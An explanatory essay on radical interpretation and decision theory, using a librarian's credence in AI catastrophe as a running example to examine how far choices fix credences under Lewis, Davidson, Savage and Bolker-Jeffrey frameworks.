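# Radical interpretation and the indeterminacy of credences in AI catastrophe

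## What does it mean for a credence to be whatever best rationalizes behavior?

Radical interpretation is the problem of working out what a person believes and wants from facts that do not already mention her beliefs, her wants or the meanings of her words. The best-known work on it is by Donald Davidson and David Lewis, from the 1970s on. The problem is closely tied to interpretivism, the view that a person has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of her ascribes to her. This view extends to credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions, represented by numbers from 0 to 1. People can have credences about AI catastrophe, in which AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

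Ruth is a school librarian who has never stated a probability of AI catastrophe, even to herself. She has read a few articles about it, pays into a pension, votes, and has two children. One friend thinks she gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance, and another thinks 30%. Ruth has no number in mind, so it is not obvious what would make either friend right. According to interpretivists, her credence is 5% if an interpretation that includes a 5% credence makes better sense of her than any that includes 30%. In the simplest version of this view, making sense of her means making sense of what she does.

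### Credence, utility and one small choice

A utility is a number for how strongly a person wants an outcome relative to other outcomes. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that the outcome will happen. Rationalizing a person's action means ascribing to her credences and utilities that give the action the highest expected utility among her options.

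Suppose Ruth has paid $100 for a train ticket, and for $20 she can buy insurance that repays the whole fare if she has to cancel. Let one dollar count as one unit of utility, and let *p* be her credence that she will have to cancel. She loses 20 whatever happens if she buys the insurance, and her expected loss is 100*p* if she doesn't. Insurance therefore has the higher expected utility if *p* is above 0.2. If she buys it, a credence of 30% rationalizes the purchase and one of 5% does not.

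That result depends on the assumption about dollars. If losing $100 would leave Ruth short of the rent, the loss may count for 200 units, and then any credence above 10% rationalizes her choice. From here on, an interpretation is a pair of one credence function and one utility function. A credence of 30% with a loss of 100 and a credence of 15% with a loss of 200 belong to different interpretations, yet both put her expected loss at 30. On either interpretation, she buys insurance at any price under $30 and refuses it at any price above. Likewise, a 5% credence in AI catastrophe affects a choice exactly as much as a 30% credence if the 5% is paired with a utility function on which the catastrophe counts for six times as much.

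### Lewis's problem of Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines interpreting a man called Karl. The interpreter starts out knowing nothing about Karl's beliefs, desires or meanings, but everything about him as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his physical history, and how all this would have gone under other conditions. From these facts the interpreter must work out Karl's beliefs and desires, as expressed both in our language and in Karl's, and the truth conditions of his sentences. Lewis took belief and desire to come in degrees, so a solution includes Karl's credences.

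Lewis's question about Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings was "how do the facts determine these facts?" He was not proposing a method of inquiry, since nobody knows as much about anyone as his all-knowing interpreter does. The interpreter is only a way to illustrate the question. Lewis assumed that two Karls exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. So if the physical facts don't fix an attitude, nothing else does.

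A credence is underdetermined by a body of facts if those facts do not settle it, whether or not some further fact does. It is indeterminate if no fact settles it. Ruth's insurance purchase underdetermines her credence that she will cancel, since 15% and 30% both fit. But suppose that once she has the insurance, and her rent is safe either way, a friend offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she cancels. She should pay up to $3 for it if her credence is 30%, but no more than $1.50 if it is 15%. The amount she would pay is a further fact about her, and it is among the facts Lewis gave his interpreter even if no friend ever makes the offer. Her credence would be indeterminate only if all such facts together failed to settle it. Similarly, if Ruth has made few choices that bear on AI catastrophe, her record of choices underdetermines her credence in it, but it does not yet follow that the credence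 is indeterminate.

Lewis connected the physical facts about a person to their beliefs through the common-sense theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how beliefs, desires, perceptions and actions normally relate. He held that these platitudes implicitly define the concepts, so that something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires if it more or less conforms to them. He thought decision theory only systematizes some of them. Of the six principles he listed, four concern language and its relation to thought, for instance that speakers normally try to be truthful and that a belief stays the same whichever language one uses to express it. The other two, rationalization and charity, do the most to determine credences.

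Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spelled this out as a requirement that what Karl does at a given moment have an expected utility at least as high as that of any mutually exclusive alternative open to him. Lewis used "behavior" to mean bodily movement. The path Karl's fingers follow counts as behavior, but describing him as signing a check already attributes an intention to him.

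Charity is the principle that an interpretation should ascribe attitudes reasonable for someone with the person's evidence and life. Lewis preferred a form that allows for Karl's having lived a different life to a cruder one that would have interpreters ascribe their own opinions to him wherever they could. On Lewis's form, some common way of learning from experience should lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence and roughly to Karl's from his, and some common set of basic values should do the same for desires. An interpreter should therefore ascribe to Karl even the mistakes she would have made in his place. The match need only be approximate, because Karl's training may or may not have taught him "to beware of hasty generalization, or to like raw eel." Charity would favor ascribing to Ruth a credence in AI catastrophe that someone with her reading and experience could sensibly have.

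Lewis also preferred that the interpreter settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, from his behavior and evidence, and only then the meanings of his words. At the first stage, the interpreter treats speech like any other behavior. If Ruth utters the words "five percent," the interpreter has to rationalize that utterance along with her pension contributions.

### Davidson's method

Davidson gave language a much larger role. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) he argued that an interpreter cannot start with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs, and so must work out her beliefs and the meanings of her sentences together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates this with a speaker who says "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. The interpreter can tell that the speaker holds the sentence true, but the speaker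 does so partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes about the weather. With only this fact to go on, the interpreter could change a hypothesis about either to suit the other. Davidson's solution was charity, in which the interpreter assumes that the speaker believes what the situation plainly gives her reason to believe, tries "it is raining" as the meaning, and checks it against her later remarks.

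Lewis objected that this put too much weight on language and too little on beliefs that show in other kinds of action. Davidson's later work partly met the objection by adding desire to the list of unknowns. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, traces the new project to a 1978 lecture and explains why Davidson wanted degrees of belief. To interpret a speaker's more theoretical sentences, the interpreter needs to know what she counts as evidence for what, as well as which sentences she holds true. For example, if she comes to hold true a sentence that means there is a patter on the roof, her credence in the sentence that means it is raining should rise.

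The model for extracting such credences was Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability," published posthumously in 1931, which showed how to recover both credences and utilities from a person's preferences among gambles. Davidson started instead from preferences between sentences. His interpreter observes that a speaker would rather one of her sentences were true than another, without yet knowing what either sentence means. He could not start from gambles because a gamble has the form "A if C, B if not C," and an interpreter who knows that Ruth prefers one gamble to another must already know how she understands A, B and C.

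From there the method runs in stages. The interpreter identifies the speaker's words for "not," "and" and "or." Next comes a rule from the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, which Rabinowicz sets out for any two sentences A and B that cannot both be true:

U(A or B) = P(A | A or B) × U(A) + P(B | A or B) × U(B)

Here U stands for utility, and P(A | A or B) is the speaker's credence in A on the supposition that one of the two is true. If A has a utility of 10 for the speaker, B has 0 and "A or B" has 3, then that credence must be 0.3. The interpreter can calculate this without knowing what A means. She starts with only the speaker's order of preference, however, and must derive the utilities from it using a representation theorem. Such a theorem proves that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility, and states how unique the description is. Once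 the interpreter has attached credences to the sentences, she can see which ones the speaker treats as evidence for which others, and begin to assign meanings on that basis.

Davidson was in one way less ambitious than Lewis, who wanted to derive beliefs from purely physical facts. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson thought it too much to ask that anyone reduce belief, desire and meaning to something behavioral or neurological, or define one of the three in terms of the others. He started from a person's preference that one sentence rather than another be true, which is already a mental state. So for Davidson, an account of Ruth's credence describes how it relates to her other attitudes and her words, and need not define it in non-mental terms.

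### Measuring a credence and saying what it is

Many people who infer credences from choices are not interpretivists. A psychologist might offer Ruth a series of bets to measure her credence in AI catastrophe, as a nurse uses a thermometer to measure a temperature that the patient has whether or not anyone takes it. On this view, Ruth's credence is a definite number, which the bets may reveal well, badly or not at all.

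The interpretivist claim is about what the credence consists in. In her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell describes his view that we have no other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like against which the best interpretation could turn out to be wrong. Suppose that everything Ruth does, and would do, fits a credence of 5% and a credence of 30% equally well. The psychologist concludes that one figure may be right but nobody can tell which, while an interpretivist who counts only behavior has to conclude that neither is uniquely right.

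Representation theorems establish which probabilities and utilities fit which preferences. They do not establish the stronger claim that probabilities and utilities are only a way of representing dispositions to choose, and someone who regards credences as hidden inner quantities can accept every theorem. The two claims are easy to confuse. Edward Elliott reports in *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defense of Lewis against his critics, that researchers who worked on the theorems commonly remarked that probabilities and utilities are "really" only a way of representing those dispositions. Elliott traces the thought to mid-twentieth-century behaviorism.

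### Elliott's reading of Lewis

On a common picture of Lewis's theory, each candidate interpretation of Ruth gets a score for how rational it makes her beliefs given her evidence, and her actions given her beliefs. The interpretation with the highest score is true by definition. Elliott argues that Lewis did not hold this view. He reads Lewis as a functionalist, someone who identifies a mental state by the causal role it typically plays. Ruth's beliefs and desires are inner states, presumably states of her brain. One of them counts as thinking AI catastrophe unlikely because of the role that such states normally play in human beings.

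In postscripts to his essay, published in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic" and illustrated the point with a mass-produced calculator. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. If a factory defect gives the state unusual effects in one unit, that unit still has the number in register 17 when it is in that state, although nobody who studied it alone would have reason to say so. Likewise, Karl might believe himself a fool even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief.

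Elliott also rejects the other half of the common picture, that the right interpretation makes the person as rational as possible. On Elliott's account, Lewis required only near-enough rationality. It is common sense that people have "a modicum of rationality," as Lewis wrote in 1994, but also that they take shortcuts. An interpretation can therefore be wrong because it makes a person too rational. Even if some ingenious assignment of credences made Ruth's pension, her reading and her lack of worry fit a single faultless plan, that would not prove that she has those credences.

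Elliott stresses that interpretation must also take into account how a person would act after receiving evidence that she never in fact receives, which matters for people who seldom face a relevant choice. In his example, Karl may fear clowns even if no circus ever comes to town, because he would run at the sight of a red nose. Similarly, suppose Ruth would regard a certain piece of news about an AI system as four times likelier if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, the news would raise a credence of 5% to about 17%, and one of 30% to about 63%. Before the news, a sixfold difference in utility exactly offset the difference in credence, so both interpretations recommended the same choices. Afterwards they may recommend different ones, since six times 17% is well over 63%. An interpreter could restore the match by also changing how much evidential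 weight Ruth is taken to give the news. Lewis expected that the fit between states and their causal roles would leave the contents of belief badly underdetermined. To choose among the remaining interpretations, he relied on limits to what it is reasonable to believe and want, a constraint descended from the principle of charity.

The texts support Elliott on most of this, but more strongly on some points than others. Even in 1974, Lewis asked only that Karl's attitudes conform to the principles "for the most part, more or less," which fits near-enough rationality. But the procedure he favored in that essay fills in Karl's attitudes from Karl's own behavior and evidence, so readers were right that it interprets one individual at a time. Lewis replaced that view in the published postscripts, but some of Elliott's finer points depend on letters that appeared only in 2020. Elliott doubts that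 the label "interpretivist" is of much use for Lewis. It still applies in the broad sense, because Lewis wrote in 1983 that having a belief is a matter of being assigned that belief by the best scheme for interpreting one's kind.

If the common picture were right, Ruth's credence would have to be determined by her own conduct and evidence. On Lewis's considered view, she could regard AI catastrophe as unlikely by being in the same kind of inner state as other people, whose choices do bear on it. This works only if human brains are similar enough for people to share such a state, and Lewis granted in a footnote that people might differ so much in their "hardware" that Karl's kind contains only Karl and the ways he might have been. The view may also fail to give Ruth a credence as exact as 5%, since, according to Elliott, Lewis thought it unrealistic to represent actual people's beliefs with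 precise real numbers.

### When two interpretations tie

In 1974 Lewis conceded two sorts of indeterminacy. Different grammars can assign the same truth conditions to all of Karl's sentences, with nothing to decide between them. There may also be several equally good compromises when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, and one of his examples was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly and still ascribe different beliefs or desires. He wrote that if you prove the known constraints allow this, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints."

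Lewis labeled this a credo and gave no argument that the missing constraints exist. The credo also covers only perfect solutions, and hardly anyone's life fits one. If Ruth is a little inconsistent, as most people are, a tie between 5% and 30% could well be a tie between compromises, which Lewis allowed from the start.

According to the postscripts, if several schemes of interpretation tie for best but conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent of the conflict. We may then ascribe to him only what the tied schemes agree on or, "more daringly," everything that any of them assigns. If the tied schemes assign Ruth credences of 5% and 30% in AI catastrophe, we could cautiously say only that she thinks it less likely than not, or daringly ascribe both credences to her.

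Davidson expected more ties between interpretations than Lewis did, and they worried him less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts one of his examples, a speaker who calls emeralds "blue." An interpreter can take her to mean green by the word and to be right about emeralds, or to mean blue and to be wrong about them. Either choice works if the interpreter keeps to it, and nothing in the world shows which is correct. W. V. O. Quine, whose work on translation Davidson built on, had concluded from such cases that there is no fact about what people mean. Davidson drew the milder conclusion that rival interpretations are different ways of recording one stable pattern in what a person says and does, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius give different numbers for the same temperature without making temperature unreal.

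How reassuring this is about Ruth depends on what the rival interpretations have in common. The two temperature scales differ only in their numbers, and a fixed formula converts any reading on one to a reading on the other, such as 5 degrees Celsius to 41 degrees Fahrenheit. An interpretation that gives Ruth a credence of 5% and one that gives her 30% would be equivalent in this way only if other differences, in her utilities or in the meanings of her words, compensated for the difference in credence in every choice she could face and every remark she could make. If the interpretations predict different behavior in even one possible choice, what Ruth would do there favors one over the other, and the comparison with thermometers fails. If they never do, her state of mind can be as definite as a temperature, but 5% and 30% would be readings on different scales. We would then have to put Ruth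 and her neighbor on the same scale before asking which of them is more worried about AI.

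## How far could a complete record of choices fix a person's credences?

Ruth has made few choices that bear on AI catastrophe, and that alone could explain why credences of 5% and 30% both fit what she has done. Suppose instead that the record is complete, so that an interpreter knows which Ruth prefers of any two things she can compare, and that her preferences are perfectly consistent. Under Leonard Savage's theorem, those preferences fix her credences exactly. Under the theorem that Lewis and Davidson relied on, they may be compatible with almost any credence in AI catastrophe between 0 and 1. The results differ mainly because Savage's theorem requires preferences about many things that could never happen.

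### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem proves that preferences satisfying its axioms fit at least one interpretation, and it also describes all the others that fit. Interpretivists need that description because if two interpretations yield the same preferences, no choice that follows from those preferences can be evidence for one over the other.

Some of the freedom is harmless. Doubling all of Ruth's utilities, or adding 10 to each, only changes the unit or the zero point, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Credences can't be rescaled this way, because certainty is always 1 and impossibility always 0. If two interpretations give Ruth different credences in AI catastrophe, they attribute different states of mind to her, or at least appear to.

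Even the strongest theorems compare only interpretations on which a person weights utilities by credences and adds them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges that someone's preferences might also fit a different kind of description, perhaps one closer to how she actually decides. It still holds that the best explanation of well-behaved preferences is that they are based on the derived credences and utilities.

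### Savage's theorem and the acts it needs

Savage published his theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out its six axioms. Savage distinguished states, the features of the world that a person is unsure about and cannot control, from outcomes, the good or bad things that happen to her. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella results in a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't.

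We can infer a person's credences from what they would stake a prize on. Suppose Ruth can win a holiday if her train is late or if a coin lands heads. If she would rather stake the holiday on the coin, and cares about the coin and the train only because of the holiday, she must think heads more likely. One of Savage's axioms requires her to choose the same way whatever the prize, and another requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every state of the world. A further axiom ensures that there are events as improbable as we like, such as long runs of heads, which let us turn comparisons into numbers. If Ruth prefers staking the holiday on three heads in a row to staking it on the train, but prefers the train to four heads in a row, her credence that the train will be late is between 1/16 and 1/8. Comparisons using more tosses narrow the interval to a single number.

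For this to work in general, Ruth must have preferences among all possible assignments of outcomes to states. With three outcomes and ten states, there are 59,049 assignments, and many are absurd, such as one that gives her a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Decision theorists call this a constant act, meaning an act with the same outcome in every state.

Describing outcomes more carefully makes the problem worse. Lemonade is nicer on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome "I drink lemonade" is worth more in some states than in others, which violates one of the axioms. The usual remedy is to redescribe the outcome as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the theorem then requires an act that produces this outcome even when the weather is cold. Similarly, to measure Ruth's credence in AI catastrophe, an interpreter might need to know how she ranks an act that gives her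 a comfortable retirement even if AI has killed everyone.

Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, reply that even this weaker requirement is disastrous for radical interpretation. If a woman called Karla gives some credence to a meteorite strike that soon kills all of humanity, some act must have the same outcome for her whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives another 200,000 years. It is hard to see how such an act could be physically possible, or how any sensible person could think it was.

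Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, says that how serious this problem is depends on how many outcomes a person distinguishes. If she cared about only two or three things, then for each of them there might well be a possible act that guaranteed it in every state. Elliott grants that most people care about far more than that. The problem is particularly bad for extinction, which would take away most of what people care about, whatever they had chosen to do.

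### The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids impossible acts because it does not divide the world into states and outcomes. People have both credences and utilities for propositions, and an act is a proposition that a person can make true. Utilities follow the rule that Davidson borrowed, on which the utility of "A or B" is a weighted average of the utilities of A and B. Ruth needs preferences only among propositions that she gives some credence, so she does not need a preference about retirement after extinction.

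Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, proved the representation theorem for this theory. Besides being complete, consistent and continuous, a person's preferences must satisfy two conditions. The first, averaging, requires that if A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" ranks between them, or level with them if they rank equally. The second, impartiality, concerns comparisons of likelihood, and Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it." Suppose Ruth thinks it would be equally bad for AI or an engineered pandemic to wipe out humanity, and let R be something much better that rules out both. If she would rather learn "AI catastrophe or R" than "pandemic catastrophe or R," she must consider the AI catastrophe less likely, because the first piece of news then gives her a better chance of R. If she is indifferent between the two, impartiality requires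 her to stay indifferent when any other such proposition replaces R.

Bolker's theorem leaves credences much less settled than Savage's does. Suppose an interpretation with credences *p* and utilities *u* fits all of Ruth's preferences. Put the zero of utility at a tautology, such as "there will be an AI catastrophe or there won't." Learning a tautology tells her nothing, so the utility of any other proposition now measures how good or bad it would be as news. For some number *c*, consider a second interpretation:

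p′(X) = p(X) × (1 + c·u(X))

u′(X) = u(X) / (1 + c·u(X))

As long as 1 + c·u(X) is positive for every proposition X that Ruth considers possible, the second interpretation fits her preferences as well as the first. The new credences obey the laws of probability, and the new utilities rank propositions in the same order as the old ones because u′ rises whenever u does. The product of p′ and u′ also equals the product of p and u. So, once the zero and unit of utility are chosen, Ruth's preferences fix the product of her credence in a proposition and its utility, but not the two separately. Apart from changes of zero and unit, only interpretations related in this way fit all her preferences.

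Suppose that on the first interpretation Ruth's credence in AI catastrophe is 0.1, with a utility of −9, and that its absence has a utility of 1. These average out to 0, as they should. Setting *c* at −0.5 multiplies her credence in catastrophe by 5.5, which makes it 0.55, and halves her credence in its absence to 0.45. The utilities become about −1.64 and 2. Every preference she has is unchanged. Other values of *c* work too:

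| c | Credence in catastrophe | Utility of catastrophe | Utility of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −90 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.10 | −9 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.55 | −1.64 | 2 |
| −0.9 | 0.91 | −0.99 | 10 |

As *c* approaches −1, her credence approaches 1, and as *c* approaches 1/9, it approaches 0. The utilities make sense as reactions to news. Someone who is 91% sure of catastrophe would not lose much by learning that it is coming, but would be delighted to learn that it isn't.

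The simpler sixfold trade between credences of 5% and 30% still worked after new evidence only if the interpreter also changed the weight that Ruth gave the news. The formula makes that change automatically because it applies to every proposition, including "the news arrives and there is a catastrophe." The two interpretations therefore still give her the same preferences after any evidence she might receive.

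### How good and how bad things could get

The range from 0 to 1 depends on the example's assumption that Ruth thinks nothing worse than the catastrophe is possible, and nothing better than its absence, which has a utility of 1. Suppose instead that she gives a little credence to a wonderful future with a utility of 9, while the average without a catastrophe stays at 1. Then 1 + 9*c* must be positive, so *c* must be above −1/9, and her credence in catastrophe must be under 0.2. If the best future she considered possible had a utility of 900, her credence would have to be under 0.101. Terrible possibilities raise the lower limit in the same way. If the worst future she considered possible had a utility of −900, her credence would have to be above 0.099.

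How tightly a complete record of preferences would fix a person's credence in AI catastrophe depends on how extreme they think catastrophe is compared with everything else that might happen. If Ruth thinks extinction is by far the worst possibility and ordinary life going on is about the best, her preferences would be compatible with nearly any credence. If she instead hopes for an astronomically good future and fears one far worse than extinction, her preferences could fix her credence to within a fraction of a percentage point.

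According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bolker's theorem yields unique credences for a person whose preferences are unbounded. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call preferences unbounded when, for every proposition the person considers, there is another that she prefers. This condition is too weak to guarantee unique credences. Suppose Ruth's utilities have no upper limit but never fall below −9. Then *c* cannot be negative, but it can be anything from 0 up to 1/9, so an interpreter could lower her credence from 0.1 to nearly 0. The value of *c* has to be 0 only if her utilities are unlimited in both directions.

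Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have unbounded preferences, and doubt even more that a person must have them to have beliefs at all. They also mention the St. Petersburg paradox, about a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of utility if heads comes up on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and a player should give up any finite good for a single game. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, conclude that unbounded preferences are irrational.

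### What every interpretation agrees on

Changing *c* affects some of Ruth's credences more than others. The change in her credence in X is c·p(X)·u(X), so it is small if X matters little to her or if she thinks X very unlikely. Her credence that a coin will land heads stays at 50% on every interpretation if heads is neither good nor bad news to her.

The ratio between a person's credences in two equally good or equally bad propositions is also the same on every interpretation that fits their preferences. Suppose Ruth's credence is 10% that AI will wipe out humanity and 5% that a pandemic will, and that both outcomes have a utility of −9. The formula multiplies both credences by the same factor, so an interpretation that raises the first to 55% raises the second to 27.5%. A complete record of her preferences would therefore show that she thinks AI twice as likely as a pandemic to end humanity,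 even if it left a wide range of values possible for each credence.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overstate the indeterminacy. They claim that for any two logically independent propositions, unless Karla thinks them almost impossible or finds them nearly neutral, some pair of interpretations will differ on which one she thinks more likely. But one of their own propositions is that it will snow in London and Karla will have a successful career, and another is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen. If Karla doesn't care where it snows, the two have the same utility, and every interpretation puts her credences in them in the same order. Rival interpretations must still order some credences differently. Ruth, for example, thinks catastrophe less likely than not on one interpretation and more likely than not on another.

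Some of the interpretations that fit are peculiar. *Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who must take a left or a right path without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. She gives each of the four combinations of world and path a credence of 1/4, so she thinks the path she takes has nothing to do with which world she is in. Going left has the higher expected utility, at 0.25 against −0.25 for going right.

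With *c* at −0.5, she still prefers to go left. But now her credence that she is in Left World is 2/7 if she goes left and 2/3 if she goes right, so she treats her choice as evidence about a hidden fact that it does not influence. The post's author agreed with commenters that this is odd, but maintained that it follows from Jeffrey's axioms and that Savage's axioms rule it out only by "cheating." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Savage's axioms is plausible only if the person believes the states are independent of her acts, so the interpreter has to know some of her beliefs before he starts.

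One commenter compared the formula to a more familiar reinterpretation in finance, where analysts can explain the same prices either by investors' dislike of risk or by adjusted probabilities. Ruth could be moderately worried, with a credence of 10%, or very worried, with a credence of 55% and utilities that make her more tolerant of risk. Even a complete list of her preferences would not show which.

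### Lewis's twisting argument

Lewis reached a similar conclusion by another route in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He assumes that an interpreter knows only how a person behaves and would behave after receiving various kinds of evidence, which is less than a full list of preferences. Elliott fills in the steps, using a simplified theory on which people maximize expected utility, update on evidence by the standard rule, and never change their basic values.

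A possible world is a complete way things could go. The interpreter sorts the worlds into groups, so that two worlds are in the same group only if Ruth does the same things and receives the same evidence in both. Anything she could choose to do, and any evidence she could have, then corresponds to one or more whole groups. Within a group, the interpreter can move her credence from some worlds to others, and change the utilities to compensate, without changing the group's total credence or average utility. All her options therefore keep the same expected utility, both before and after any evidence. Lewis called this twisting her credences and twisting her values in a countervailing way.

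In Elliott's example, a group contains three worlds with credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9. The total credence is 0.6, and the average value is (0.3 + 1.2 + 2.7) / 0.6, or 7. A twisted interpretation gives the same worlds credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5, which leaves both the total and the average unchanged. Suppose that AI destroys humanity a century after Ruth's death in the first world, and never does in the other two. The twisted interpretation triples her credence in the first world, yet nothing she could do would show which interpretation is correct.

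Unlike the Bolker-Jeffrey formula, twisting changes Ruth's preferences. She prefers the third world to the first on the first interpretation, and the reverse on the twisted one. But all three worlds contain the same behavior and evidence, so she never chooses between them. The argument therefore does not need her utilities to be bounded, and it does not depend on Jeffrey's theory in particular. Elliott notes that Robert Williams has adapted it to Lewis's own causal decision theory, and that a similar argument works for theories like Savage's.

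The twisting argument applies less to a catastrophe that Ruth would live to see. Her evidence would differ between worlds with the catastrophe and worlds without it, so they belong to different groups, and twisting doesn't change a group's total credence. Her choices still may not fix those totals. Elliott argues that they don't, partly because he doubts that even her hypothetical choices would reveal enough of her preferences.

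Two features of a real person might help the interpreter. One is that her beliefs and desires may be separate parts of her brain state, which could occur in other combinations. Combining Elliott's original credences with the twisted values would give an average of 6, and combining the twisted credences with the original values would give 4.5. An interpreter who also considered how Ruth would act with the same beliefs and different desires might therefore be able to reject the twisted interpretation. But this would not help the interpreter reject an interpretation that merely shuffles the numbers, giving the three worlds credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 9, 6 and 3. That interpretation also triples her credence in the first world, but every recombination of the original beliefs and desires has a shuffled counterpart with the same average.

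What people value can also depend on what they believe. For instance, a man who believes he is in a loving relationship may come to care more and more about his partner's welfare. Two interpretations that differ on whether he believes this would then predict different values later, and eventually different behavior. Elliott doubts that values typically change systematically enough to defeat Lewis's argument.

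Lewis expected charity to exclude most of the twisted interpretations, though Elliott points out that he gave little argument for expecting it.

### The trilemma for interpretivists

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson turn these difficulties into a general argument against relying on decision theory for radical interpretation. They assume that Karla has definite beliefs, but dispute the claim that someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce them. They argue that every existing representation theorem has at least one of three defects. Some theorems leave several conflicting interpretations possible (underdetermination), some require preferences to meet conditions that no actual person's preferences meet (inapplicability), and some require information that the interpreter could not get from the physical facts (inaccessibility).

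The underdetermination in Jeffrey's theory is a problem for Davidson as well as Lewis. Davidson's interpreter assigns meanings so that most of the sentences a speaker holds true come out true. Suppose that Ruth holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above one half. She then holds true the sentence that means there will be an AI catastrophe if her credence in it is 55%, but not if it is 10%. If her choices fit both credences, the interpreter doesn't know which sentences should come out true. A different threshold would only create the same problem for other sentences.

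Savage's theory avoids underdetermination, but it relies on acts that nobody could perform or even consider possible. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that the theorist draws up the list of states, outcomes and acts. The physical facts do not show whether Karla divides up her situation in the same way.

Joyce adds a second basic attitude to Jeffrey's theory: being more confident of one proposition than of another. If these comparisons are orderly enough, together with Karla's preferences they fix unique credences. But an interpreter who knows only her preferences cannot tell whether she makes such comparisons, or what they are.

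Richard Bradley instead adds preferences about conditionals, sentences of the form "if A, then B." In his example, someone might prefer learning that "if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" to learning that "if there is beef, there will be beer." Such preferences are common, and adding them makes the credences unique. An interpreter can offer Karla a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice would reveal which of the two conditionals she prefers. Davidson's interpreter could show her the sentences, but his method for identifying "and" and "or" works only for words that make the truth of a whole sentence depend solely on the truth of its parts, which Bradley's "if" does not do.

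Joyce would not regard the underdetermination in Jeffrey's theory as a defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine what a person believes. That is a good defense of Jeffrey's theory, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the idea that choices alone make Ruth's credence what it is. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, treats the range of fitting probabilities as imprecision built into the theory. An interpretivist could accept this and say that Ruth's credence is the whole range. But in the example where the range runs from 0 to 1, she would then have hardly any opinion about AI catastrophe, except in comparison with other things.

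Interpretivists can reply to the charge of inapplicability that Lewis required only near-enough rationality. This works well for someone whose preferences are slightly inconsistent, but less well against the objection to Savage, because Ruth may not rank impossible acts at all, even carelessly.

A better reply is that Lewis's interpreter need not apply decision theory before charity. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that he must, because he cannot apply charity until he knows how Karla understands her evidence and what credences she started with. But he can consider complete interpretations, starting credences included, and ask of each whether it fits her behavior and whether it would be reasonable for someone with her evidence. Lewis was asking what makes an interpretation correct, so it doesn't matter if nobody could find the correct one by following steps. The reply does require saying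 what evidence a person has without mentioning her beliefs, and Elliott accepts that much of this work remains. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson do not claim to have ruled out every decision theory that might escape the trilemma. They think it foolhardy to expect one, because any conditions weak enough for all believers to satisfy are likely to fix only the products of credence and utility.

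## Why is extinction an especially hard case for reading credences off choices?

Savage's theorem fixes Ruth's credences only if we assume that a good is worth the same to her in every state of the world. That assumption is plainly false for extinction. A pension is worth a great deal to Ruth if humanity is still around when she retires, and nothing if it isn't. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a good varies with the state of the world. If an interpreter allows for this, even the huge set of preferences that Savage required does not fix her credence in extinction, so observing more of her choices would not solve the problem.

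### From 5% to 50%

Suppose that an interpretation gives Ruth a credence p(s) in each state s, and a utility u(s, x) for having x in that state. For each state, pick any positive number k(s), and define a second interpretation:

p′(s) = p(s) × k(s) / K

u′(s, x) = u(s, x) / k(s)

K is the sum of p(s) × k(s) over all the states, and dividing by it makes the new credences add up to 1. When we multiply a new credence by a new utility, k(s) cancels out, so each option's new expected utility is its old one divided by K. Ruth's ranking of her options therefore stays the same.

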